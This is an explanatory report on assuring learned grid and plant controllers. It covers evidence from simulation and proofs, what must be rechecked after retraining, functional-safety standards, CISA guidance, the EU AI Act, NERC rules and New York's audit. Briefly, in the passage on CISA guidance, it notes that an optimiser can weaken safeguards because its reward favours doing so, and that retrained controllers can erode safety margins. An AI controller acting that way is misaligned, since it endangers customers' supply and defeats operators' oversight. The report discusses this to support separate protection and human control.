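Simulation can produce 1,560 weeks quickly, but those weeks provide this evidence only if the simulator represents the real grid well. Suppose the simulator omits a kind of voltage disturbance that occurs once every five years and always makes the controller fail. The real failure rate is then at least one in 260 weeks, twice the permitted rate, however many simulated weeks the controller completes without failing. Simulating more weeks reduces uncertainty about the controller's performance in the simulator, but it doesn't make the simulator more accurate. Weeks generated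 by varying the same two years of weather are also not fully independent.

Proofs about a grid model have the same weakness, since they hold only for the model's equations. "Verification" also does not always mean proof. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), a learned stability test passes verification if a set of sampled grid conditions contains no counterexample. This is useful test evidence, and the rule of three applies to it.

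### What has to be checked again

When an operator adds a requirement, such as an emissions limit, without retraining the controller, earlier results about the old requirements still hold. The operator has to check only the new requirement, though the controller may not meet it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes this case, where the network is fixed and the question changes, from one where the network changes.

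Adding a goal to the reward and retraining produces a different policy. It may choose different actions in the same states and move the grid into states that the old policy avoided. Results from the weeks spent testing the old policy are therefore not a reliable estimate of the new policy's failure rate, even if both policies use the same software and network size.

| Earlier evidence | Status after retraining with a new goal |
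|---|---|
| Test record of the policy | Void |
| Proved bounds on its network | Void |
| Model-checking results for a switch | Void until someone measures the new policy's probabilities |
| Proof that a separate check blocks every unsafe action | Valid if the check, the possible actions and the grid model are the same |
| Physical limits on equipment | Valid while the equipment and its condition are the same |
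| Tests of protection equipment | Valid for the same settings and operating conditions |

If the new goal requires a new type of action, such as charging a battery, the runtime check needs a new proof. The fallback controller may also have to take over in harder conditions than earlier handover tests covered, for example if a cooling controller now keeps rooms warmer and runs fewer chillers.

Engineers can prepare for retraining by separating the proof about the plant from the proof about the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, describes a method in which engineers first prove a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. If they can then show that a network obeys this rule, the guarantee applies to that network for unlimited time. After retraining, they must verify the new network against the envelope, but they don't have to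 repeat the proof about the plant.

Engineers also need a record of which results depend on which assumptions, whether or not the law requires them to reassess a changed system. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), on the design of computing hardware, keeps such a record as a graph and rechecks only what changed and everything that depends on it. In one example, this reduced solver queries from 92 to 27. For a grid controller, a new policy would require new tests and network bounds, and a new power line would also require engineers to repeat the proof of the runtime check.

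Protection equipment is the safeguard that depends least on the controller, since a relay disconnects a plant at the same measured voltage whichever policy is running. But it is designed to prevent damage to equipment, and it can do that while customers lose power, as happened in the Iberian blackout.

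## What official rules and guidance require

Official rules can restrict a controller's trade-offs by making reliability a limit that no other goal may override, or by requiring a new assessment when someone adds a goal to a running controller. Grid codes set firm limits but mostly predate learned controllers. Rules written for AI focus on assessment, and they may not cover many controllers that only save money or energy. Functional-safety standards, which are older, are largely independent of the controller's goals and rely on a separate protection system that the controller cannot alter.

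### Protection kept apart from control

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Both separate protection from ordinary control. The control system adjusts valves and pumps to keep the plant running well. A protection function detects one dangerous condition, such as excess pressure, and responds by putting the plant into a safe state, for example by closing a fuel valve. Designers normally give the protection function its own sensors, logic and valves, so that one fault cannot disable both systems.

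This separation limits the damage a badly weighted optimiser can do. It may push the pressure up to the trip point, but it cannot move the trip point or hold the fuel valve open. Unless the protection fails at the same time, the result is an unwanted shutdown rather than an explosion.

IEC 61511 also does not let owners substitute good ordinary control for protection. Unless they build the control system to the safety standard, they may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from it, and they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). These limits apply to a learned controller even if its record is spotless.

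A new goal can still make accidents more likely by making the protection act more often. For a protection function that rarely has to act,

accident rate ≈ demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the plant reaches the trip point once every ten years, and the protection system fails on one in 200 of these demands. An accident then happens about once in 2,000 years. If a retrained controller saves energy by running closer to the trip point and reaches it once a year, an accident happens about once in 200 years, even though the protection system hasn't changed. If demands come more often than once a year, the standards stop treating the protection as a low-demand function and instead rate it by dangerous failures per hour, so the engineers have to redo the calculation.

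IEC 61511 requires owners to compare the actual demand rate with the one they assumed in the risk assessment. With one demand a year, this comparison could take several years to reveal a mismatch. The standard also requires an impact analysis before owners change the protection system. Changing a weight in the ordinary controller is easier to overlook because it leaves the protection system as it was.

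The method also requires a safe state to go to. A refinery is usually safest when it stops, but when a grid stops, its customers lose power, as in the Iberian blackout. Grids therefore still need limits such as N-1 security to maintain service.

Standards bodies have begun to fit AI into this scheme. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies AI by its relation to the protection function. AI may be part of that function, outside it but able to affect it indirectly (for example, by changing how often the protection has to act), or so well separated that it cannot affect it. An energy-saving controller on a plant with separate protection usually belongs in the second category. The report sets no requirements, but a follow-on specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to do so.

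### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries published the broadest official advice on AI in operational technology (OT), the systems that run physical plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the joint work of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It has four principles:

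1. Understand AI, including its particular risks to physical plant.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task better than established technology.
3. Set up governance and testing.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

The guidance creates no legal duties, and following it is voluntary.

In their advice on choosing a system, the agencies treat safety partly as a factor to weigh and partly as a limit. They say owners should consider security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety together. But in a fictional example about predicting generator failures, they separate goals from requirements. The goals are 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and 10 per cent better overall equipment effectiveness. The requirements include reliable detection of failures and few false alarms.

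Neither requirement includes a numerical target, and the two conflict. A system that raises fewer alarms will cause less unnecessary maintenance but is likely to miss more real failures. The cost goal also favours fewer alarms, at least in the short term. The only risk the agencies name in the example is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure would do more harm to the electricity supply. An owner who copied the example would still have to decide how many missed failures to accept.

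The agencies come closer to setting a firm limit on operation when they advise owners to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. They also advise owners to plan how staff can bypass or replace the AI when it fails. In the BCOOLER cooling trials, Trane's ordinary controller served as the fallback system. But owners choose the thresholds themselves, so even a weak limit would satisfy the advice.

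Model drift is the loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data, for example because the owner has changed the production process. Adding a goal can cause a similar mismatch in an unchanged plant by moving it into states the training data didn't cover. The agencies recommend monitoring against safe operating bounds to detect both drift and model changes that affect safety. This could catch a harmful new goal, but only once the controller was in operation.

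The agencies also tell owners to keep updating models with new operating data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. This implies a new check after every retraining, but the agencies don't specify which tests to repeat or treat a change of objective separately from retraining. A reinforcement-learning controller could therefore be updated faster than evidence of its safety is produced.

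The agencies name bypassed safety processes as another main risk. They focus mostly on attackers, who could manipulate data, models or software so that the AI gives wrong results or gets around safety measures. An optimiser can also weaken a safeguard without any attacker because its reward favours doing so, but the agencies say little about this. Most of the companies that contributed to the guidance sell network or security products, which may explain the emphasis on attackers.

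The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of physical plant without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, owners should add points where a person can step in. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, which would weaken manual control as a fallback.

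Having a person approve each action works better for day-ahead switching plans than for fast faults. Nobody could have done so during the last 38 seconds of the Iberian voltage rise. When events move that fast, people can set the limits and the fallback beforehand, but a machine has to apply them.

The agencies write that current international AI standards mainly suit office and business IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They also say it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for physical plant.

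### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes this category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

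According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system originally qualified if its provider meant it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also qualified if its malfunction would endanger them, even if nobody had built it for safety.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed what counts as a safety function. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whether a system has one depends on the provider's intended purpose. According to its seventh recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a system intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function.

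As a result, an agent trained to damp dangerous oscillations is more likely to count as a safety component than one trained only to lower costs, even though the second has a stronger incentive to use up the safety margin. Adding a safety goal can bring a controller under the strict rules, which adding a cost goal to a pure optimiser normally will not do. A controller that saves energy and prevents overheating is not "solely" an optimiser, but its provider could describe the temperature limit as a condition of good performance.

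It is less clear how much of the consequence test still applies. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and the seventh recital still refers to systems that "could have an adverse impact on the health and safety" of people. That description fits a cost optimiser whose malfunction could black out a region.

An older recital in the Act suggests the separation used in functional safety. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. By that description, the main controller of a cooling plant would probably not count as a safety component, while a runtime check that used AI would.

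Keeping a human in charge does not necessarily take a safety component out of the high-risk class. Providers can exempt systems that they judge to do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interprets these exemptions narrowly. Under the draft, scoring or ranking inputs goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and giving a specific recommendation goes beyond preparing a decision. A tool that ranks switching plans would probably stay high-risk if it counted as a safety component, even though operators made the choice. Courts may disagree, since the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

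### Duties, changes and dates

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life so that the remaining risk can be judged acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. The system must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and the Act suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve this. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it.

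Under these duties, the provider must state a threshold but can largely decide its level. It could accept a small probability of overload in return for lower emissions, if it could defend that choice. In the European transmission grid, the operating limits come from the 2017 regulation on system operation, which binds the operator whatever software it uses.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system enters the market or service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. A change in the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts. For infrastructure, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, without an outside body. An operator that substantially modifies a system it bought takes on the provider's duties.

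The Act does not mention reward weights, but its definition suggests how it would treat common changes to a high-risk controller:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| New weights within a range the provider assessed in advance | No new assessment |
| Unplanned emissions goal that affects robustness or risk | New assessment |
| Unplanned goal with no effect on compliance or purpose | No new assessment, but the provider needs evidence |
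| Same controller in a plant whose behaviour has drifted | Not a modification, but part of continuing risk management |

In practice, a retrained controller has to be tested before it can be legally classified, because the classification depends on whether retraining affected compliance. The first row also gives providers a reason to assess a range of weights at the outset. This assessment is only worthwhile if the tests cover the whole range. In the one-line example, a test at a weight of 1 would have missed the danger at 4.

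None of these high-risk duties apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment of July 2026 moved the date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. The duties will cover a controller already in service when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. An operator might therefore avoid adding a useful safety goal to an old controller, or add one and describe the change as minor.

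The delay was a response to complaints that the rules were too burdensome. Parliament and the Council acknowledge that technical standards and national assessment bodies were late, which made the burden heavier than expected. They also found the old definition of a safety component too unclear for providers to apply, and feared that it would class too many systems as high-risk. The transport organisation ERTICO welcomed the outcome, describing the new framework in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* as more proportionate and friendlier to innovation.

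The complaint about late standards is convincing, because a provider cannot easily show that a controller is robust enough when nobody has agreed how to measure robustness. The case for excluding optimisers is weaker for infrastructure than for consumer products, because a cost-saving grid controller continually determines how close a shared network runs to its limits, which a convenience feature in a household appliance rarely does.

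### North American reliability standards

In North America, grid operators must treat reliability as a limit, whether a person or a program chooses the action. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. Transmission operators must assess the grid's real-time state at least every 30 minutes, half as often as European operators run their outage simulations. If the grid exceeds a limit whose violation could cause cascading outages, they must bring it back within a set time of no more than 30 minutes, even if taking longer would lower costs or emissions.

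NERC requires certified people to fill the control-room positions responsible for real-time reliability. A learned controller could advise them or carry out actions under their authority, but it could not replace them.

NERC's cybersecurity standards are less helpful on AI. As a blog post on Energy Central points out, NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important, so they neither permit nor forbid it. The post warns utilities not to assume they can therefore use AI wherever they like. According to the post, the main question is what new risks AI brings to systems that monitor or control the grid. The lack of explicit rules leaves utilities in the awkward position of having to predict how an auditor will apply standards written for other software.

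The standard on configuration changes, CIP-010, comes closest to requiring a new check when a utility adds a goal. Before changing the recorded software configuration of an important control system, a utility must identify which cybersecurity protections the change could affect, and it must verify them afterwards. Installing a retrained policy might count as such a change. But the check is meant to find weakened access controls or open network ports, so a policy that keeps less voltage margin could pass it. Editing only a number in a settings file may not change the recorded configuration, so it may not trigger the check.

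### New York's audit of utilities

New York regulators are starting by finding out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission opened what *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the order gave utilities 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, so the first reports were due in mid-November. Utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks.

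Utilities will continue to file twice a year and must state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). A controller that gained a goal between two filings might therefore appear in the next one, up to six months later, but that filing would only disclose the change, not approve it.

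The regulators fear that problems such as invented outputs, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness" could harm safety and reliability. Brittleness is the concern closest to a badly specified reward, since a brittle controller works well in familiar conditions and fails outside them. Rory Christian, who chairs the commission, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks.

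Utilities have so far responded cautiously. National Grid said it was reviewing the inquiry and would supply the inventory, and cited its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, listed customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early as uses of AI. Regulators also mentioned predicting outages, analysing drone data on vegetation and freeing up grid connection capacity for large customers. All of these uses inform people's decisions, and none involves a controller that acts on the grid every few minutes.

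The commission defines AI as a system that pursues "a given set of human-defined objectives", the same wording used in the December 2025 guidance. The reported requirements cover uses, model types and policies but do not mention the objectives or their weights. A utility could describe a future controller as "voltage optimisation" without revealing how much voltage margin the controller may give up to reduce losses. Regulators could close this gap by asking, for each AI system that controls equipment, which quantities it optimises, which limits it cannot override, and when the utility last changed either.
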